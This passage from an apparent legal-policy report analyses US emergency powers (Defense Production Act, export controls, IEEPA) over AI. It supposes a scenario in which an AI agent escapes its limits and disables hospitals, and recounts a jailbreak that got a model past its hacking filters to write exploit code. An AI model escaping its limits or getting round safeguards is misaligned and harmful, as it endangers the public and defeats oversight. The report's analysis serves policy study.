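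AI laboratories could probably use section 708 to share safety findings. Protecting critical infrastructure counts as national defense, and the Congressional Research Service describes FEMA's pandemic agreements as a way to coordinate information-sharing. After Case 1, laboratories might exchange details of how the agent escaped its limits and test their own agents for the same fault. The attorney general's finding could be an obstacle, though, because competitors can often share safety information lawfully without special protection, and the more harmless the exchange, the harder it is to show that it needs a formal agreement. The government's best answer would be that cautious company lawyers were blocking the exchange.

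A joint pause in training is much harder to justify, because an agreement by leading competitors to stop developing better products is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. But section 708 does not explicitly require an agreement to increase production. If one laboratory's agent had just disabled hospitals and other laboratories were training similar agents, a pause could plausibly help protect critical infrastructure. The attorney general would have to explain why sharing the findings, or letting each company decide alone, would not be enough. A 60-day pause on training one kind of agent, with a test for ending it early, would be easier to justify than an open-ended halt to all frontier training.

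Even an approved pause would bind only the companies that joined, and a company that refused could use the time to catch up. The government could press it to join, but section 708 contains no power to compel it. The agreement would also not protect companies from foreign competition law, which matters to those that sell their models around the world. Nobody could arrange a joint pause within hours, so the companies would have to stop individually at first, then use section 708 to reduce the legal risk of a longer pause.

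In Case 2, an agreement could let laboratories pool what they know about the stolen model and how to detect its use. In Case 3, where a pause would help the rival, it could let them share compute or divide up research for a government project. Section 708 can therefore be used to speed up AI development as well as to restrain it, but only with the companies' consent. It is still the part of the act best suited to restraint, because this use strains its wording less than an order to switch off a cluster would strain the word "allocate".

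### Paying for new capacity

Title III, the act's funding power, is a tool for acceleration. The government can use it to support manufacturers and to guarantee loans to critical infrastructure providers so they can restore essential services. A power company could get such a guarantee after Case 1 or Case 2. For AI, the most likely targets for funding would be chip packaging, electrical equipment and power supply. Title III could also support data centers if the president treated their computing services as an industrial resource that the national defense needs.

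For purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies, the law requires a formal determination, as well as an act of Congress once spending on a single industrial shortfall passes $50 million. The president can waive both requirements in an emergency. The president can also waive them without an emergency, to avert a shortfall that would severely impair the national defense, and the Congressional Research Service reports that presidents do so with some regularity. Biden used the waiver in February 2023, and Trump used it in each of a series of energy determinations in April 2026.

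Money is a firmer limit, because an emergency declaration does not supply any. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the act since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion in one pandemic law. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, more than twice that total. The largest items in the request included $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. By comparison, the largest AI data centers cost tens of billions of dollars each.

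Congress has not yet passed a full-year budget, so this request is still pending. A stopgap law funds the government until December 11, but it generally bars the Pentagon from using that money for projects that had no funding in fiscal year 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). An AI program started in a crisis this month would therefore need money already in the Defense Production Act Fund or a new appropriation. At the end of each fiscal year, the fund can keep at most $750 million in uncommitted money, not counting sums appropriated that year, and any excess returns to the Treasury.

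The government has also used Title III to buy shares in companies. In July 2025 the rare-earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, which would make the Pentagon its largest shareholder. The law allows the president to "make provision" for purchases and subsidies but does not explicitly mention shares. A president could cite the deal as a precedent for investing in a chip maker or an AI laboratory, although no court has approved the interpretation that the law covers buying shares.

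Most of the recent spending has gone elsewhere, some of it to energy projects, including a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilization into a general means of subsidizing favored industries. A program for AI data centers would attract the same criticism, but the breadth that Grabow dislikes would also make the program easier to defend in court.

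Title III suits Case 3 best, because more chips and electricity might help to overcome a rival's lead. Unlike a rated order, Title III can increase the supply of both. It is too slow for the first weeks of Case 1 or Case 2, because power plants and chip factories take years to build. The law also limits its payments to companies in the United States and Canada and, in some circumstances, Australia and the United Kingdom, so the government could not use it to pay a factory in Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made, to expand.

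### The December 11 deadline

The act has always been temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Some renewals lasted five years or more, but recent ones have been much shorter. The act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since set new expiry dates of January 30, September 30 and December 11, 2026.

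The latest date comes from section 2004 of the September stopgap, which replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026". The House passed the Senate's version on September 1, according to ABC News' *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections* (2026), so both chambers approved the clause.

Congress had not passed a replacement by November 30, according to Trapnell (2026), *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. 710 WOR's *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026) still gave December 11 as the deadline on December 6. A new stopgap would not automatically extend the Defense Production Act, because the September law extended it in a clause separate from the funding. The annual defense policy bill could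 include an extension instead, as it did in December 2025. That bill was also unfinished on November 30, according to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026).

Four sections have no expiry date. They cover voluntary agreements, the review of foreign investment in US companies, the ban on wage and price controls, and a shield that protects companies from liability for obeying orders under the act. A lapse would therefore affect the main powers differently:

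| Power | During a lapse | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Title I orders | No new orders under the act; other laws still support military orders | Accelerate |
| Demands for information | Open to dispute | Supports restraint and acceleration |
| Voluntary agreements | Still available | Restrain or accelerate, by consent |
| Title III funding | No new awards; existing contracts continue | Accelerate |
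| Foreign investment review | Still available | Act against foreign buyers |

It is unclear whether the president's power to obtain information would outlast the act, because two provisions conflict. Section 705 grants the power while the act is in effect and for two years afterward, but the expiry clause ends section 705 along with most of its title. If the government relied on the two-year period to demand a company's test results, a company that did not want to hand them over would cite the expiry clause.

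The act lapsed in late 2025, during a government shutdown. About six weeks later, in November, the law that reopened the government revived the act. The table shows the effects of the lapse.

An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, is a better guide to a crisis because it included the Gulf War. In January 1991, days before the air campaign against Iraq, President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that used other statutes to keep military orders ahead of civilian ones. One was the Selective Service Act, which covers supplies for the armed forces. A president facing Case 2 or Case 3 during a lapse could do the same for military compute. Those laws would help much less in Case 1, because orders from hospitals and power companies are civilian.

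### What H.R. 7688 would change

The main proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which would extend the act to September 30, 2031. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it with two Republicans and two Democrats on February 25, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic its ultimatum. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. In June, Davidson proposed adding it to the defense policy bill in his *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

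The bill's most important change for an AI crisis is a requirement for a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes the bill as allowing the use of Title I only in a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill's text appears to apply this condition more narrowly. It adds the condition to section 101(b), which limits the president's control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Section 101(a) gives the president the power to put government contracts first and to make companies accept them. The bill's only change to that section is to delete the words "or appropriate", so that an order would have to be "necessary" to promote the national defense.

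On that reading, the president would need a declared emergency to ration AI chips across the economy, but not to place a rated order for compute or to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. If courts adopted the Research Service's broader reading, all three actions would require a declared emergency. In Case 1 or Case 2, the president could declare one the same day, so the requirement would hardly slow the response. It would matter more in Case 3, because the president would have to declare an emergency before anything had visibly gone wrong, or rely on an existing one, such as the 2023 declaration on sensitive technologies. The bill would also limit civilian rationing to one year, with a possible 180-day extension.

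Other changes would affect the milder powers. The maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order or refusing to provide information would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. Title III would lose both its emergency waiver and the rule that makes Congress approve spending above the threshold, so the president would have less need for a waiver. The government could not use Title III to acquire shares if that left it holding 15 percent or more of a company. A new subcommittee would be required to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect the national defense.

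The text first introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives went further in some ways. It would have limited demands for information to what was "necessary", which would have made a broad reporting rule like Biden's harder to defend. It would have removed the ten-day wait before officials could approach companies about a voluntary agreement, which would have helped if laboratories needed to coordinate quickly. It would also have sent every civil challenge under the act directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., so a company in Anthropic's position could not have asked a local trial judge for a temporary restraining order.

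## Export controls and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export-control law, has no expiry date, unlike the Defense Production Act. It gives the president broad authority over goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Its usual targets are foreign buyers, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used it against Anthropic, and within hours two of the company's models were offline for everyone, including Americans.

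### Items, exports and releases

The act covers the export of an "item", which the U.S. Code (2021) defines as a commodity, software or technology. Technology means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. For example, an AI chip is a commodity and the instructions for making it are technology, so shipping the chip abroad or emailing the instructions abroad is an export.

An export can also happen without anything leaving the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's own country, called a deemed export. For example, if a chip designer in California shows a controlled design to a colleague from India who is on a temporary visa, that counts as exporting it to India. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a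 permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee, so students and engineers on temporary visas are included. Companies organized abroad are also foreign persons.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* (2016), a company releases technology when it lets a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or when it shares the technology in speech or writing. The deemed export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016), excludes object code, the machine-readable version of a program that a computer runs.

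Commerce usually controls an item by adding it to a published list. An "is informed" letter is quicker, because the Bureau of Industry and Security only has to decide that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk and write privately to the company making them. The company can apply for a license, but Commerce may refuse. The letter does not bind competitors with similar products, and they may not know about it.

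### The ordinary use: keeping chips from China

Commerce has mostly used these powers to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The Biden administration published sweeping chip controls in October 2022, which some commentators compared to the Cold War containment of the Soviet Union, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). Commerce has also supplemented the published rules with private letters. After the 2022 letter to Nvidia, it was still sending the company letters about sales to China in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

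Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the typical letter requires a company to get a license before dealing with particular customers, and is often a first step toward a public rule. The American company loses some sales but can still serve everyone else.

These controls had largely not applied to AI models. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it. When Anthropic released its new models a year later, Commerce was not enforcing any export control on who could use an American AI model.

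### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that use it for cyber defense. A person close to the company, quoted in the Miami Herald, said the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

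Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a jailbreak (a way around Fable 5's safeguards), and the government learned of their report. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said that the government first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent its letter when that failed.

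Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Amodei arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any destination abroad or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that the company had switched off both models for all users by midnight.

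Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday, and talks continued daily. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic could use it too. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

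Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic added a new filter to block the reported technique. Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1, after nearly three weeks.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Both sides agree that the Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

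The administration considered the jailbreak very serious. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks described the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

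Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order, that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it had reviewed found a few simple vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

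Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it published specific findings that others could check, while the government published no evidence. If weaker models could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers.

The government's best argument is that a minor jailbreak could be a warning of a more serious one. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model with filters. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

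This argument applies to every model with similar abilities, because no developer knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks, yet the government reportedly had no plans to restrict the others. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing office, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for Commerce because, when a House member later asked who had analyzed the risk, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, pointed to the same center, according to S&P Global (2026).

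### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's letter did not bar Americans in the United States from using the models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

A foreign person is defined by citizenship and immigration status, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A French student in Ohio, for example, counts as a foreign person but has an American internet address. Business accounts were also a problem, because an American company may have foreign staff in the United States and offices abroad. Anthropic could be sure of complying that evening only by switching the models off for everyone.

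With more notice, Anthropic might have asked users to prove their status. A developer that already did so could have cut off foreigners and kept serving Americans. The order's domestic effect therefore depended on how quickly it took effect and how Anthropic signed up its customers. A president who wanted to restrain a model's domestic use could not count on the same result against a developer with better identity checks.

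The June 26 letter avoided the problem by approving organizations instead of individuals. An American power company on the list, for example, did not have to separate its foreign engineers from its other engineers.

### Is remote use of a model an export?

The order depends on the claim that someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. When a user in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server, and the user receives an answer but not a copy of the model. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* explains that companies typically keep the weights of such models on servers in the United States.

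For years, Commerce had published guidance to the contrary. In January 2009, the bureau advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations. In 2011, it added that maintaining cloud servers does not, by itself, make a foreign technician the recipient of an export of the customers' data on them. However, controlled software or technology that the technician sees could still require a license, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What happens in the cloud stays in the cloud*. According to DeButts (2014), the bureau advised in November 2014 that letting customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it does not export the program to them.

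All three opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce could change its position, but it would have to explain why a frontier model differs from other cloud software.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government would point to distillation. Someone who sends a model a very large number of questions can use the answers to train another model, which then acquires some of the first one's abilities. On this view, access to a model gradually transfers its technology. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek use distillation.

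The essay disputes this argument. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not by itself a release. The regulations also exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backward from it to source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distilling a chatbot should not make access to it a release. Distillation also requires an unusually large number of questions, so restricting suspicious accounts makes more sense than cutting off every foreign user.

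### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress has been considering, would settle part of this question by letting Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports of them. Its main purpose is to stop companies in countries such as China from using the cloud to rent advanced chips they are not allowed to buy.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The vote is evidence against the June order's legal basis, since the House would have had little reason to grant Commerce a power it already had. The vote is not conclusive, because Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about existing law. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the announcement of the Senate version by Sen. McCormick's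 office, says only that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address remote access".

After the House vote, the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. It was still moving through Congress on July 30, when the law firm Freshfields published *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

Enacting the Remote Access Security Act would not necessarily make an order like the one in June lawful. Under the House version, Commerce would still have to show that the model is a controlled item. The Senate version applies to remote access through cloud infrastructure. IAPS, an AI policy institute, considers that definition too narrow in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. A court might well doubt that a chatbot subscription counts as cloud infrastructure.

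### Controlling weights, answers or all access

Commerce could have chosen a narrower target. Rozenshtein compares controls on a model's weights, on its dangerous answers and on any use of it:

| What needs a license | Who loses access | Legal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Giving someone the weights | Foreign recipients of a copy, including the developer's own foreign staff | Strong |
| Giving dangerous answers, such as code for a cyberattack | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable |
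| Letting someone use the model at all | All foreign users, and in June everyone | Weak |

Weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself, and a company can send them abroad or hand them to a foreign employee. But a license requirement for weights would mainly affect a developer's foreign researchers, because ordinary users never receive the weights. The company might need some of those researchers to repair the flaw that worried the government. Rozenshtein warns that over a longer period the requirement would make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad.

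Controlling the model's answers would target the danger more directly. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which include some software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote a working attack for a foreign user, that answer could arguably be controlled technology. The user would certainly have received it, so Commerce would not have to prove that using the model is itself an export.

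Lutnick's letter instead covered the two models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop or use. Commerce could say it had to block all access because Anthropic's filters might let a dangerous answer through. But an answer that a model has not yet written is only potential access to technology, which Commerce's 2016 rule excludes.

Treating the model as the controlled item was also new. According to Mayer Brown, earlier controls covered weights or source code. The regulations do list "models" as a form of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before large AI models.

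The regulations also exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and according to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption. It doesn't fit perfectly, because Fable 5's users never received a copy of the software. But it still creates a problem for Commerce. If letting people use Fable 5 counts as giving them the software, Anthropic had already given it to the public, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see what the company exported.

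### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), concerns emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows "interim controls", including a notice to one person that an export needs a license, so using a letter was permissible.

The statute is stricter about what such a letter can cover. According to the text on GovInfo, Commerce may control only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires an interagency process that considers foreign progress in the technology and the likely effect of controls on American development, and that includes a public comment period.

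On June 18, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had done this and whether other models, including ones with published weights, had the same abilities. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). At a House hearing in July, Kessler said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required.

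That answer is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires identification before control, unless an earlier process had already identified frontier models as a technology to control. Commerce could reply that interim controls would be useless if it had to invite public comments first, but they would still be useful after identification, while the department was writing a full rule.

The same section also forbids Commerce to use this power on anything covered by the sanctions law's exemption for "informational materials", such as publications and films. The Harvard essay describes that exemption as a limit that the export regulations lack, but Congress wrote it into the section that Lutnick cited. No court has decided whether an AI model or its answers count as informational materials.

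Kessler's answer works better for the second source, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which does not call for interagency review. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, lets the bureau require a license for "specific exports" that carry an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. The risk must involve Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela or one of a few others. The rule defines military-intelligence use fairly narrowly, as developing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of an armed service's intelligence organization.

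A model that is unusually good at hacking would interest such organizations, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave Commerce some factual basis for its concern. But the order also covered people such as a Canadian accountant or a Japanese student. The best defense of that breadth is that Anthropic did not know who its users were, so a Russian officer could have claimed to be Canadian when signing up. The officer could just as easily have claimed to be American, though, so the same reasoning would justify banning all anonymous use. Such a ban finds only weak support in a rule about specific exports to a short list of countries.

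The rule also creates a presumption that Commerce will deny any license application. Anthropic's realistic option was therefore to persuade Lutnick to change or withdraw the requirement, which it did.

Both provisions apply only if there is an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. Even without one, the 2018 act lets Commerce control Americans' activities that support foreign military intelligence services, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has extended its regulations to cover some of that support. This power could stop Anthropic from knowingly serving an account run by Russian military intelligence, but it would not justify cutting off everyone else.

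A license requirement for weights would probably survive in court if Commerce followed the right procedure, and a requirement for specific dangerous answers might too. The claim that all foreign use of a model is an export looks much weaker. Commerce could strengthen its legal position by publishing a control for the whole industry. Mayer Brown suggests using a holding category in the regulations (0Y521) to set technical thresholds that developers could check in advance. That would treat companies more evenly, but it would cover ordinary users only if remote use counted as an export. Sanctions law would not be an easy substitute, since the Harvard essay describes it as an even weaker basis for the June order.

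### The lawsuit and the warning that followed

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington, D.C., on June 23. It said it had a contractual right to Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded Commerce's authority and asked the court to set it aside.

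The court never ruled on that argument. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning".

The end of the lawsuit left Commerce free to send a similar letter to another developer. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next laboratory cooperate with the voluntary review system in the president's June 2 executive order. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer deciding whether to take part in the reviews would have to consider that an order from Commerce could make its main product unavailable in an evening, even if a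 court might later find that order unlawful.

Members of both parties were uneasy about how Commerce was using its powers. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone. Meanwhile, S&P Global reported that the bureau had not added any entities to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

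### Export controls in the three crises

In Case 1, the domestic accident, the agent runs on the developer's own American systems and no foreigner is involved, so there may be no export to control. Commerce could still send a letter about the underlying model, arguing that a foreign military would want a tool that can disable hospitals. If the developer could not sort its customers by nationality, it would probably have to withdraw the model from all of them, which would also stop other people from using it to run similar agents.

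But the letter would not require the developer to switch off its own agent, and the developer's American staff could lawfully keep it running. A judge might also see the letter as a pretext, since the emergency had nothing to do with foreign military intelligence. Export controls are therefore a poor way to stop the agent, though they might briefly stop the model from spreading.

In Case 2, the foreign attack, a license requirement comes too late to protect the stolen weights, but it can still make them harder to use. The thieves need chips to run the model, and Commerce could send letters the same day to stop American companies from selling chips to them or to suspected front companies. If the thieves instead rent computing power from an American cloud company, the bureau's 2009 opinion is an obstacle, which the Remote Access Security Act would help remove. Until that act becomes law, the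 rule on supporting foreign military intelligence might cover the cloud company if the thieves belonged to a military service and the company knew whom it was serving.

Commerce could also use licenses to improve security at the laboratory that lost the weights. If the laboratory needed a license for its foreign researchers to handle the weights of its next model, Commerce could attach conditions, such as stricter limits on copying. This would not stop American researchers from working.

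These measures would do much less if the attackers were using a model whose developer had already published its weights. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because everyone used it through the company's own systems or its cloud partners. But people who have downloaded published weights can keep running the model whatever the developer does, and the exemption for widely disseminated software would probably protect further distribution too.

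Congress recognized part of this problem in the 2018 act when it wrote that one country's controls are generally less effective if foreign sources already supply the same item. Anthropic's tests provided a small example, in which a Chinese model found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Commerce would do better to focus on the chips attackers need to run a published model on a large scale and the weights of more capable models that remain private.

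Export controls are most useful in Case 3, where a foreign rival is ahead. Commerce could restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment within hours of an intelligence briefing, drawing on settled rules and years of practice. This would slow the rival only to the extent that it still depended on American technology, and it would not speed up American laboratories.

Restricting models instead of chips could easily backfire. Controls on model weights would make it harder for American labs to employ foreign researchers, and a ban on foreign use would take away revenue that helps fund the labs' research. A rival might lose the chance to distill American models, but that would matter less as its own models caught up.

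## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act: sanctions, asset freezes and the foreign-threat requirement

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers almost any dealing in which a foreigner has a stake, including a bank transfer, a share purchase or a cloud subscription. Export controls, by contrast, apply only to exports, and nobody has settled whether using a model over the internet counts as one. But the president can use IEEPA only against a threat from abroad, so it gives him strong powers against foreign attackers but little power over an American company whose product has gone wrong.

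### The four conditions

IEEPA occupies sections 1701 to 1708 of title 50. Section 1701 of the U.S. Code (2000) contains the first three conditions below, and section 1702 contains the fourth:

1. The country faces an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to its economy, its foreign policy or its national security.
2. The source of the threat lies wholly or in substantial part outside the United States.
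3. The president declares a national emergency over that threat.
4. The order concerns property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest", or a transaction involving such property.

Presidents have had little trouble finding an extraordinary threat and declaring an emergency. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, according to the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), and the oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. The government argued in *Learning Resources* that courts may not review a president's emergency declaration.

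An order requires both a foreign source for the threat and a foreign interest in the property, and these are the harder conditions to meet for AI. If a Japanese pension fund owns shares in an American developer, there is a foreign interest in the shares but no foreign threat. If a foreign spy persuades an American to attack a hospital from his own computer, the threat is arguably foreign, but no foreigner has an interest in the computer.

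IEEPA also lets the president use its powers only against the threat for which the emergency was declared. The text published by OFAC, the Treasury office that runs sanctions, requires a new declaration for a new threat. A president therefore could not use the 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks to deal with an accident at an American company.

### What the president may then do

The official text on GovInfo begins with financial powers over foreign exchange, bank transfers, currency and securities. A broader clause covers property of every kind. Together they let the president do five things:

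- **Investigate.** The president can require anyone to keep records of a transaction and report on it under oath, before, during or after the event, as the copy of the act on OpenJurist shows.
- **Block.** Treasury can freeze property so that nobody under US jurisdiction may deal in it. It can also do this temporarily while it investigates.
- **Regulate or compel.** The president can set conditions on a transaction, or order someone to carry it out.
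- **Prohibit.** The president can forbid a transaction or cancel one that has already happened.
- **Confiscate.** If foreigners attack the United States, or it is engaged in armed hostilities, the president can take the property of foreigners who planned, aided or took part. The government can then use or sell it.

Confiscation goes further than blocking, which leaves ownership unchanged. If Treasury blocked a foreign company's data center in Virginia, it could keep everyone from using the machines, but the government would probably need to confiscate them before running its own models there. Congress added the confiscation power after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but did not define the kind of attack that would trigger it. To use it against hackers who disabled a hospital network, a president would have to argue that the hacking was an attack. Even then, the president could take only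 the attackers' property, not that of an American laboratory they had stolen from.

Willfully violating an IEEPA order can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. An AI executive would have much more reason to fear those penalties than the Defense Production Act's, which are at most a $10,000 fine and one year in prison.

### Orders that already reach AI

Four executive orders issued under IEEPA already affect AI or could easily do so:

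| Order | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 13694 (2015) | Sanctions for malicious cyber activity from abroad | In force; emergency renewed for a year from April 1 |
| 13873 (2019) | Foreign adversaries' technology in US networks | In force; emergency renewed in May |
| 13984 (2021) | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Order in force; Commerce's rule still only a proposal |
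| 14105 (2023) | American investment in sensitive technologies, including AI, in countries of concern | In force; emergency renewed in August |

The 2015 order is the most useful one after a theft. The emergency it declared covers malicious cyber activity when its source or the people directing it are wholly or substantially outside the country, according to the renewal notice in the Federal Register (2026). On February 24, 2026, Treasury used the order against Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian dealer in hacking tools, and his company Matrix, which operates as Operation Zero. Reuters (2026) reported that the sanctions covered four people and three entities, some of them in the United Arab Emirates. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) says the sanctions were imposed for the theft and resale of American cyber tools that were trade secrets.

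This case is a close precedent for stolen model weights because the tools were also digital. The sanctions could only make it a crime for Americans to do business with the dealer and make it harder for him to get paid in dollars.

On the same day, the State Department made the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, a separate sanctions law against stealing trade secrets. The government used that law again in October against Chinese venture capital funds. The Treasury notice *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (OFAC, 2026) froze the funds' property and barred Americans from buying significant amounts of their equity or debt. It made an exception for importing goods.

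Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also threatened AI developers with sanctions. In July, days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with published weights, he said the administration would examine prominent Chinese models for stolen American technology. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) noted that such sanctions would be the first aimed directly at Chinese model makers.

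The suspected theft is distillation, which would be harder to prove than a theft of weights. Someone who distills a model asks it questions, often through ordinary accounts, and keeps the answers, rather than taking the weights, which the developer keeps secret. The developer's terms may forbid this, but Treasury would have to explain why breaking them is theft. That question may matter less under IEEPA, because its general powers don't require a proven theft, only a foreign threat and a foreign interest.

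The 2019 order lets the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. In June 2024, Commerce used it to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Securing the Information* (Trump, 2026) extended the underlying emergency on May 11. Commerce could use the same procedure against a Chinese AI service that American hospitals had built into their software.

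Banning a downloadable model would be harder. According to SiliconANGLE, Axios reported in July that the administration was considering a ban on all open-source Chinese models, though officials later distanced themselves from the report. Commerce could stop a Chinese company from selling support for its model. It would have much more trouble stopping an American hospital that had already downloaded the weights from running them on its own computers.

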